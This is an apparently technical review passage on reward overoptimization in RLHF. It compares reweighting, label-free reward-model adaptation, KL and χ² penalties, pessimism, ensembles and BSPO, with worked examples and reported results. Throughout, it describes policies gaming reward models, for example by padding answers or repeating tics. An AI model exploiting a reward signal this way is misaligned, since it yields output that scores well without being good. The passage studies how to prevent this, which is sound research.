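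Other training choices can preserve the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of it, but the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which developers choose for other reasons. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the usual loss with one that falls more slowly as the margin grows, so a heavy weight continues to affect the classifier. This loss worked better than the usual one on image data that shifted between training and testing. Raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further, which is the opposite of OCRM's flattening.

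These results probably apply only partly to reward models, because the effect of the weights takes many passes through the data to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, and Ono and colleagues trained their summarization reward models for only one. After a pass through 8,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models had a loss close to that of guessing, so they were still far from separating their data. Weights should still affect a reward model at that stage.

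It is unclear whether reweighting helps in practice. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large empirical study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. The study's explanation for earlier successes was that their baselines were poorly tuned. Results are more encouraging in a related setting, supervised fine-tuning of language models. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each example by the density ratio of the whole response and reports strong performance from this simple scheme.

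### Weighted Preference Optimization

Researchers have also weighted the comparisons used in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*), which multiplies the DPO loss on each comparison by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses. They derive the weights by supposing that one samples pairs indefinitely from the current policy and keeps only those already in the labelled dataset. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$.

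WPO's weight doesn't divide by the probability that the pair had of entering the dataset, so it isn't a density ratio. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it gives the right correction only if the policy that wrote the responses produced every response equally often. In the three-answer example, if each type is a single response, using WPO's weights to shift the reference data toward the $\beta=0.5$ policy gives a mix of 89% ordinary, 7% thorough and 4% padded answers. The policy's actual mix is 16%, 12% and 72%. The common answers count twice, once because the dataset contains many of them and again through the weight.

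A practical reason to leave out the denominator of the density ratio is that the required probabilities may be unavailable. Zhou and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 63,000 comparisons whose responses come from other models, including GPT-4. OpenAI doesn't publish these probabilities for GPT-4's responses.

The product of two whole-response probabilities is tiny and varies enormously between pairs, so WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This still gives lower weights to prompts that allow many good answers, because the policy spreads its probability over more tokens. The final version corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. For example, if the policy chooses evenly among ten tokens, each token's probability and the average are both 0.1,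 so all ten get a weight of 1.

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions. On it, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 24.4% when trained with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate was 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. These figures are averages over five runs, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Without the final adjustment for uncertain prompts, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%. Average scores on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, barely changed.

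In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO did better than DPO in three of six settings, including a rise from 43.7% to 47.0% for Pythia 1B on summarization, and worse in the other three, including both chat settings. They nevertheless describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) presents a related method that does estimate the ratio between the current policy and the one that produced the data, and that addresses the high variance. The paper reports less overoptimization than with other ways of restraining DPO-like methods.

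Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting by the probability of only one of the two responses. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as using both, but weighting by the preferred response was worse than unweighted DPO in most settings. A correction for covariate shift would need both ratios, so this result suggests that WPO helps partly for another reason. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which is more useful when the policy might actually give them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the weights, old comparisons may give worse results than labels on the current policy's own responses.

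## Adapting the reward model to policy outputs without new labels

Reweighting helps little when the old comparisons contain hardly any responses like the current policy's. Developers can still sample new responses from the policy, which takes only computing time, and several methods use these samples to update the reward model without asking raters to compare them.

The samples show what the policy now writes, but not which responses are better. In the three-answer example, 10,000 samples from the $\beta=0.5$ policy would show that 72% of its answers are padded. But if none of the old comparisons includes a padded answer, the labels and samples give no reason to prefer a score of 3 for padded answers over a score of −1. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how quality relates to the unlabelled text.

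### Agreement as a sign of quality

One option is to assume that the answer a policy gives most often is probably right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) borrows this idea from self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and keeps the most common answer. The paper's framework, Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), starts with ordinary RLHF. It then refits the reward model using samples from the trained policy and trains a new policy, starting again from the supervised fine-tuned model.

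The variant of RLP that relies on agreement, synthetic preference generation (SPG), makes its own comparisons from unlabelled prompts:

1. Sample ten responses to a prompt from the trained policy.
2. Group the responses that imply one another, as judged by a separate language model trained for this purpose.
3. Discard the prompt if the largest group has fewer than five members.
4. Treat the group's highest-scoring response, according to the old reward model, as preferred to a random response from outside the group.

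The reward model then trains on the original comparisons and the synthetic ones together, using the usual loss.

Lang and colleagues tested SPG on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 10,000 prompts for the original comparisons and 20,000 unlabelled prompts. On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, SPG raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from PPO's 46.8% to 50.2% when language models simulated the raters, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human raters. The gain on each of two smaller benchmarks, with 100 and 80 prompts, was equivalent to three or four prompts. The gains are consistent but small, and the AlpacaFarm figures for PPO came from an earlier paper.

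They also compared ways of labelling the synthetic pairs, using the simulated rater to check the labels.

| Source of the synthetic labels | Label accuracy | AlpacaFarm win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compares two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| Old reward model compares two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, only prompts with enough agreement | 59% | 50.2% |

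The old reward model's labels raised the win rate by 2.1 points over PPO, so agreement accounts for only the remaining 1.3 points of SPG's gain. Even SPG's labels are wrong 41% of the time. Random mistakes would mostly shrink the differences that the reward model learns, but systematic ones would teach it the wrong preferences.

The new labels are likely to contain systematic mistakes because the old reward model chooses the preferred response within the largest group, so its biases carry over. If a padded answer makes the same points as several ordinary ones, they fall into the same group, and a reward model that favors length will choose the padded one. In Lang and colleagues' data, the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the others 449. They regard the longer responses as more comprehensive, which may be right, but a bias toward length would produce the same pattern.

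The other problem is that common answers needn't be good. Suppose the groups match the three types of answer in the example. Under the reference policy, ordinary answers would nearly always form the largest group, and the response from outside it would be thorough about 90% of the time, so most labels would prefer the worse answer. Under the $\beta=0.5$ policy, at least five of the ten samples would be padded about 97% of the time, so nearly every label would favour padding. Optimization makes overrated responses common, and SPG then labels them as better because they are common.

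Discarding prompts with little agreement among responses avoids some of these mistakes. The largest group contained only 20% of the responses to a prompt asking for a good addition to a fruit salad, but 70% of the responses to a request for synonyms of "tenacious". Lang and colleagues observe that open-ended prompts tend to have too little agreement to pass the filter. The reward model therefore gets no new data on the prompts where a policy has the most ways to raise its score without improving.

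Ackermann and colleagues used SPG as a baseline for OCRM, the reweighting method from the last section. They implemented SPG themselves because they couldn't find public code, although Lang and colleagues' paper links to a repository. They lowered the threshold to four responses out of ten and used a larger model to judge implication because both changes slightly improved the results.

| Task | Policy | PPO | SPG |
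|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 57.1 ± 9.7% |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

The first row gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, and the others come from one seed each. The 5.8-point gap in the first row is about one standard error. On summarization, PPO trained on 300,000 samples while SPG trained on 200,000. These results give no sign of a reliable benefit from SPG, though they don't show that it is harmful. The large standard deviation also suggests that SPG's effect varies a lot between runs.

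### Features shared by old and new responses

The second variant of RLP makes no synthetic comparisons. Unsupervised multi-view learning (UML) takes two of the policy's responses to the same prompt and treats them as two views of the same thing. It represents each response by a probability distribution over internal features, $p(z\mid x,y)$, and adds the following loss to the usual one on old comparisons:

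$$-I(z_1;z_2) + D_{\text{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid x,y_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y_2)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information one response's features give about the other's, so the first term rewards keeping what the two share. $D_{\text{SKL}}$ averages the KL divergences in both directions and penalizes features that differ between the responses. UML reached 49.1% on AlpacaFarm with simulated raters and 56.5% with human raters, slightly below SPG in both cases.

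UML helps if two responses to the same prompt differ mostly in superficial ways, but a reward model has to score the differences between them. If one response is thorough and the other is padded, the extra loss pushes the model to represent them alike. The existing labeled comparisons counteract this only for the kinds of differences that raters have already judged. The loss applies to a separate projection of the model's last layer, not to the score, so it affects the score only indirectly. This may explain why UML did no visible harm.

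Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, instead look for features common to two whole sets of responses. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from an old distribution and unlabelled responses from a new one. They train a second network, the critic, to distinguish the two sets using the reward model's internal features. They train the reward model to prevent this while still predicting the old labels. If training succeeds, the features no longer indicate which policy wrote a response.

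The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least average distance that one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other. Wu and Choudhury justify minimizing this distance with the bound

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice and $K$ is the fastest rate at which its score can change.

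The bound needs a further assumption, because $W_1$ compares the feature values of the old and new responses but ignores which responses win. Suppose the old losers have a feature value of 0, the old winners have a value of 1, and the score is four times this value. The old error is then $\sigma(-4)$, or 1.8%. If the new responses also have values of 0 and 1 in equal numbers, $W_1$ is zero and the bound puts the new error at 1.8% or less. But if the new winners are the ones at 0, the new error is 98.2%. DIAL therefore helps only if matching the two sets puts new winners near old winners.

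Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of failure with an example in which the old task is to pick the vegetable from a list of fruits, and the new task is to pick the fruit from a list of vegetables. A model could match the features of the two sets while learning the rule "not fruit", which is always wrong on the new task. In a less extreme test with five categories of food, DIAL did better than training on old labels alone for all 20 combinations of old and new categories. It raised average accuracy from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

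DIAL's other results depend on how well the old preferences apply to the new data. A reward model trained on English Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 62.1% on posts machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. DIAL raised this to 66.1%, about the same accuracy as training on labelled translations gave. Translation is a favourable case because it changes the words but mostly preserves which answer is better. When the old data were short fragments of student arguments and the new data were full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores only from 0.51 to 0.56, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

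Matching whole distributions also assumes that the mix of good and bad responses stays the same, although the purpose of RLHF is to change it. In the three-answer example, 90% of the old answers are ordinary, while 72% of the $\beta=0.5$ policy's answers are padded. With a perfect match, most padded answers would be placed among the old ordinary ones and receive scores of about 0 instead of 3. A policy retrained from the reference policy at $\beta=0.5$ would then reach a true reward of 0.42, almost exactly the same as with correct scores.

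If the reward model had been right from the start, the same procedure would make it worse. The $\beta=0.5$ policy would then give thorough answers 42% of the time, up from 9%. A perfect match would place about four-fifths of these thorough answers among the old ordinary ones, so the reward model would stop rewarding most of the improvement.

Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during PPO. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 questions that test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through the questions, they sampled one response per question and adapted the reward model to these responses. Across three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than with a fixed reward model.

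This is some evidence that continual adaptation can help, but the fixed reward model received no further training, so the benefit could partly come from extra passes through the old labels. The task also suits DIAL because the correct behaviour is either to comply or to refuse, and a refusal probably looks much the same whichever policy wrote it.

### Wider gaps between scores

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, started from a different symptom. As PPO continued, their reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, trains the reward model to separate these responses again. For $k$ responses to a prompt, it measures the separation as

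$$J(\phi) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)|\big).$$

Each update first takes a trial step that increases $J$ on the policy's samples, giving parameters $\phi' = \phi + s\,\nabla J(\phi)$ for a small step size $s$. It then calculates the gradient of the usual loss on old comparisons at $\phi'$, and applies this gradient to the original parameters $\phi$. For small steps, the loss at $\phi'$ is approximately

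$$L(\phi') \approx L(\phi) + s\,\nabla L(\phi)\cdot\nabla J(\phi).$$

The last term is negative when changes that reduce the old loss also spread out the new scores. MetaRM therefore favours ways of fitting the old comparisons that also separate the new responses.

Because of the absolute value in $J$, the method widens a score gap regardless of which response is ahead. This can help when the reward model ranks new responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, since Razin and colleagues showed that such scores slow policy training. But if a padded answer scores 3 and a thorough one scores 1, increasing $J$ extends the padded answer's lead. Even if no rankings change, wider gaps act like a weaker KL penalty, so they can push the policy past the point where the true reward peaks. The scores may also be close because the responses are equally good, in which case widening the gap only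 adds noise.

Dou and colleagues ran several rounds of MetaRM and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, calculating $J$ from five sampled responses per prompt. Human evaluators compared the resulting policy with the supervised fine-tuned model on 100 prompts per task. The table shows wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
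| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69–19 |

Dou and colleagues interpret the drop in the last round of each task as a sign that the method has reached its upper limit. But with only 100 prompts, the four-point drops in dialogue could easily be due to chance.

The best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, by 58 to 18, 67 to 5 and 54 to 27. The comparisons don't include several rounds of PPO with a reward model refit in the usual way, so they don't isolate the effect of the wider score gaps. MetaRM didn't change accuracy on held-out old comparisons. On the policy's new responses, Dou and colleagues measured how far apart the scores were, which the method directly increases, but didn't measure how often the reward model ranked the responses correctly.

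### Updates during policy training

More recent methods update the reward while the policy is training instead of between rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, its internal activations as it processes a response. An attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text, and the hidden states' influence grows during training. After each policy update, R2M trains only this layer and the final scoring layer, which keeps the added computation low.

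R2M builds training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, using the reward model's own ranking as the label. The usual loss pushes the two scores apart, and a second term spreads the scores further. As with MetaRM, the reward model becomes more confident in its existing ranking, and padded answers that already score highest would become the preferred examples.

The hidden states add information that the text-only reward model lacks. In the policy's deeper layers, they were more alike for responses with the same human preference label than for responses with different labels. R2M therefore relies on this relationship persisting as the policy changes, and on the old reward model's ranking being good enough to teach the new layer to use the hidden states. R2M would fail if the policy came to represent overrated responses in the same way as good ones.

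Adding R2M to the RL algorithm RLOO raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3 points on summarization. The AlpacaEval gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for some of the uncorrected gain.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that self-generated labels often fail to produce a reliable evaluator and that human preference data are still necessary. *CoRe* (2026), which continually refits a reward model for video generation on the generator's current samples, likewise attributes the problem to a lack of supervision on the kinds of output that optimization creates.

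Another language model can supply some of this missing supervision. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and subtract penalties from its score. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores, looks for undesirable behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. The method removes a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

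Dynalize needs no new human labels, but it isn't label-free in the same sense as the other methods, because what counts as bad depends on the two language models. It helps if they detect faults that the reward model misses, and fails if they miss the same faults.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and creative writing. Over the last 50 steps, Dynalize averaged 3.84 on a counselling benchmark and 60.8 on a writing benchmark, compared with 3.39 and 56.0 for the reward model alone. The reward model's score was lower with Dynalize on both tasks, as one would expect if the penalties stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model.

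Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". With Dynalize, replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty explicitly covered them.

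## Keeping the policy close to the reward model's data

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and keep the policy near responses that the reward model scores reliably, usually with a KL penalty. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations use this penalty, while other constraints on the policy tend to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

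### What the KL penalty achieves

For a suitable $\beta$, the KL penalty has the same effect as searching for the highest-scoring policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. This limits the harm that errors in the reward model's scores can do, but it doesn't correct them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge".

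Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their 2022 experiments and found that it worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the two scores. This may be because, under the tilting formula, the tilted policy has the highest possible reward model score for its KL divergence, whether or not that score is right. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also discourages large steps away from the most recent policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

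Later results look better for the KL penalty, partly because they compare it with unrestrained training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies against a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the unpenalized runs evidently continued well past their peak. The comparison also uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers wouldn't know in practice.

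The penalty slows training even when it works, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that some recent projects omit the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, as in mathematics. The covariate-shift account supports this choice, because a rule that compares a final answer with the known solution should be about as accurate for a new policy as for the old one, which leaves less reason to keep the two close.

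### Errors with heavy tails

The section on the density ratio gave an example in which a policy's average error rose by 15 points at almost no KL divergence. The proof by Kwa and colleagues shows how this happens. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a reference response scores above $t$. Now take a policy that gives such responses with probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by roughly $c$ or more, and its KL divergence is about

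$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{Q(t)}.$$

If $Q(t)=e^{-t}$, this is close to $c$ for large $t$, so each extra point requires about one nat. If $Q(t)=1/t^3$, it is about $2c\log t/t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

A stronger penalty doesn't help when scores are heavy-tailed, because the constant $Z$ in the tilting formula is then infinite for every positive $\beta$ and the penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that whether training would find one of these policies depends on the training dynamics.

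They also prove a reassuring result for light tails, but it needs a strong assumption. Suppose the reward model's error is independent of the true reward among reference responses. The tilting factor then splits into $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$ and $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, and the second part cancels when one averages the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[r_{\text{true}}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}\big]}.$$

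The policy does exactly as well as it would with a perfect reward model, and weakening the penalty only helps. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent of quality. They clearly aren't in the three-answer example, where the only error is on the worst type of answer. The errors in that example are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, yet the true reward still collapses. Kwa and colleagues' finding that real reward models look light-tailed therefore rules out the extreme failure that heavy tails cause, but the true reward can still collapse when errors depend on quality.

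### The case for a χ² penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues assume much less about the errors. They require only that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation $q$ among the reference policy's responses. One can derive their guarantee as follows:

1. Rescale the score and the true reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the results $s$ and $g$.
2. Write $s = q\,g + \varepsilon$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $1-q^2$ and is uncorrelated with $g$.
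3. Average over the current policy's responses, which gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = q\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon]$.
4. Apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, as in the coverage bound. The average of $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2}$.

Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

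Maximizing the right-hand side maximizes a guaranteed minimum on the policy's true reward. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the reference policy. The better the correlation, the weaker the penalty needs to be. In the three-answer example, $q$ is 0.40, and at $\beta=2$ the bound guarantees a gain of 0.012, close to the actual gain of 0.015.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. With a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by

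$$1 + \frac{r_\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_\phi]}{\beta},$$

as long as none of these factors is negative. The factor grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The true reward then rises by $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{true}}, r_\phi)/\beta$. So a positive covariance in the original data keeps helping until some response's probability reaches zero, while under a KL penalty it guarantees only the first small step.

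In the example, that point comes at $\beta=0.12$. The policy then gives 75% thorough and 25% padded answers, for a true reward of 0.50. The highest true reward under any KL penalty is 0.095. If $\beta$ falls further, padded answers come to dominate under the χ² penalty too. The example favors the χ² penalty because thorough answers start out nine times as common as padded ones. If the reward model scored padded answers above about 7.7 instead of 3, the correlation would be negative and the guarantee would no longer apply.

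The measured advantage in RLHF is much smaller. The best χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 (standard deviation 0.07 over five seeds), against 16.81 (standard deviation 0.27) for the best KL penalty, so the difference could be due to chance. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more to developers who can't tune against the true reward.

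### Pessimism

KL and χ² penalties treat all unfamiliar responses alike, even if the old comparisons are informative about some of them. Pessimism instead lowers a response's score according to how uncertain its estimated reward is. The policy maximizes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward probably exceeds.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights fitted by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the usual comparison loss. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the policy's responses and $v$ the features of some reference response. The pessimistic value of a policy is

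$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared responses differed in each feature. If the raters rarely saw two responses that differed in some feature, a policy that relies on that feature gets a large deduction. The factor $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

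In one constructed case, the plain fit fails however large the dataset is. The case has four possible responses and two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Raters compare A with B many times, and B with C only once. The first weight therefore depends on a single label. B is worse than C, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive, and the policy picks A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B can't correct this.

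The pessimistic policy deducts a lot from the scores of A and B, because those scores depend on that one label. It deducts little from D's score, even though no rater has seen D, because the comparisons of A with B measure D's only feature precisely. The policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

The general proof relies on the pessimistic value being, with high probability, no higher than the true value for any policy. The method chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so that policy's true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. The shortfall is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values, which depends on how uncertain the data leave that policy's value. This is the single-policy coverage from the section on the density ratio, measured in features instead of probabilities. Uncertainty about bad policies doesn't weaken the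 guarantee, because the method avoids them.

The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence region may not contain the true reward, so pessimism protects against missing data but not against misspecification. For nonlinear reward models, the bound on the fitted parameters includes an error that doesn't vanish with more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute for it.

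Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make a reward model pessimistic by training it against its own best-of-$n$ choices. At each step they sample several responses, find the one the reward model scores highest, and lower that response's score relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses. They also keep minimizing the loss on the old comparisons. In the three-answer example, this would lower the scores of padded answers, since few old comparisons involve them and the loss would hardly change, whereas lowering the scores of thorough answers would contradict many labels and raise the loss.

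On Reddit summarization, the method raised the best-of-$n$ win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic scores without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data and still performed well, which suggests that distance is harmful mainly when the scores are too optimistic.

### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

A simpler way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested two versions with four reward models each. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the four scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

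Suppose four reward models score a padded answer 3, 2, 0 and −1, and all score a thorough one close to 1. The averages are about equal, but the padded answer's lowest score is −1, and subtracting its variance of 2.5 from its average gives −1.5. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance therefore ranks the thorough answer higher. But if all four models have learned to reward length, they will all give the padded answer about 3, and neither method will help.

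This second case seems realistic. The four models in the experiment shared their training data and starting model and differed only in random seed. Responses from policies trained with the variance penalty grew almost to the generation limit, as they did with ordinary PPO. Worst-case optimization kept responses shorter. Dai and colleagues report that overoptimization still occurred with the ensembles, and cite earlier work that also found only a partial benefit.

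Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. Dai and colleagues describe a method that needs less compute and estimates uncertainty from the inputs to a single reward model's last layer. The estimate is close to Zhu and colleagues' formula, with those inputs as the known features. The method has a similar weakness, because it assigns low uncertainty to a padded answer if the network represents it much like a thorough one.

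### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai and colleagues' method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), checks whether the reward model's training data could plausibly have contained a response. They keep the language-modelling output of the network that becomes the reward model, and train the network to score responses and predict the next token in the comparison data at the same time. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below one in 10,000.

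The method then changes the training target for PPO's value function. The target stays the same after a supported token, but after an unsupported one it becomes a fixed value lower than any real score, so the policy learns to avoid that token. In the idealized version, this change does not affect the values of fully supported policies, and training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

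To test whether support matters, Dai and colleagues paired responses from three ordinary PPO runs with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. They treated a larger gold model's rankings as correct. When the PPO response was supported, the reward model ranked 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs correctly, about the same as on its test set. When the PPO response contained unsupported tokens, accuracy was only 58%, 62% and 59%, and these responses became more common during training. This is direct evidence for the covariate-shift account, although optimization also favours responses that the reward model overrates, which may explain part of the gap.

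With reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended higher than the scores of PPO with a KL penalty and both ensembles. BSPO also continued to improve at KL divergences where penalized PPO had already declined. In another test, GPT-4o judged the policies instead of a gold model. The initial policy had an Elo rating of 1178.

| Method | Elo at step 79 | Elo at step 158 | Win rate against initial policy at step 158 |
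|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 47% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1202 | 1195 | 52% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 62% |

Results were similar for thresholds between one in 10,000 and one in a million, but improvement was slower at one in 1,000 and one in 10 million.

BSPO misses some rare responses because it checks one token at a time. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, has a probability of $10^{-300}$, but all of its tokens are supported. In the three-answer example, the reference policy already gives padded answers 1% of the time, so BSPO would probably treat them as supported and do little to stop them from becoming more common. BSPO suits cases where the policy starts writing a kind of text that isn't in the data.

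### What the policy gives up

Every restraint also blocks some improvements. Suppose the example included a fourth type of answer, excellent answers, with a true reward of 5 and a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model scored them correctly. At $\beta=2$, they would remain rarer than one in 50,000. They would become as common as ordinary answers at $\beta=0.36$, but padded answers would then make up 92% of the policy's output. Excellent answers outnumber padded ones only below about $\beta=0.22$, where the penalty is so weak that the policy mostly gives the highest-scoring answers. That works here because the reward model scores excellent answers above padded ones. If it scored padded answers 5 or higher, they would outnumber excellent answers at every penalty strength.

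Pessimism can do better if the old comparisons provide information about the features of excellent answers, as they did for response D. Otherwise it steers the policy away from those answers. BSPO excludes them if they contain even one unsupported token.

The policy loses more by staying close to the reward model's data when the reward model generalizes well. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, comparisons contain no information about unseen responses, so avoiding those responses sacrifices nothing on average. Real reward models generalize to some extent, so a strict constraint rules out some unseen responses that they could have scored accurately.

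### Moving the reference

A common compromise is to restrain each stage of training but let the reference policy move between stages. This doesn't help much in theory if the reward model stays the same. By the tilting formula, $k$ rounds with penalty $\beta$, each starting from the last round's result, lead to

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r_\phi(y)/\beta},$$

which is the ideal solution for a single round with penalty $\beta/k$. Two cautious rounds at $\beta=1$ produce the same 72% of padded answers as one round at $\beta=0.5$.

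*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a blend of the initial and current policies as the reference. On three datasets, this method reached higher rewards at lower KL divergence than methods with a fixed reference. But the researchers measured its divergence from the blend, which moves with the policy, so the comparison probably favours their method. If a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ is split equally between the initial and current policies, repeated rounds converge to the optimal solution for a coefficient of $\beta/2$ with only the initial policy as the reference. This limits how far the policy drifts, but the reward model's errors still affect the direction of the drift.

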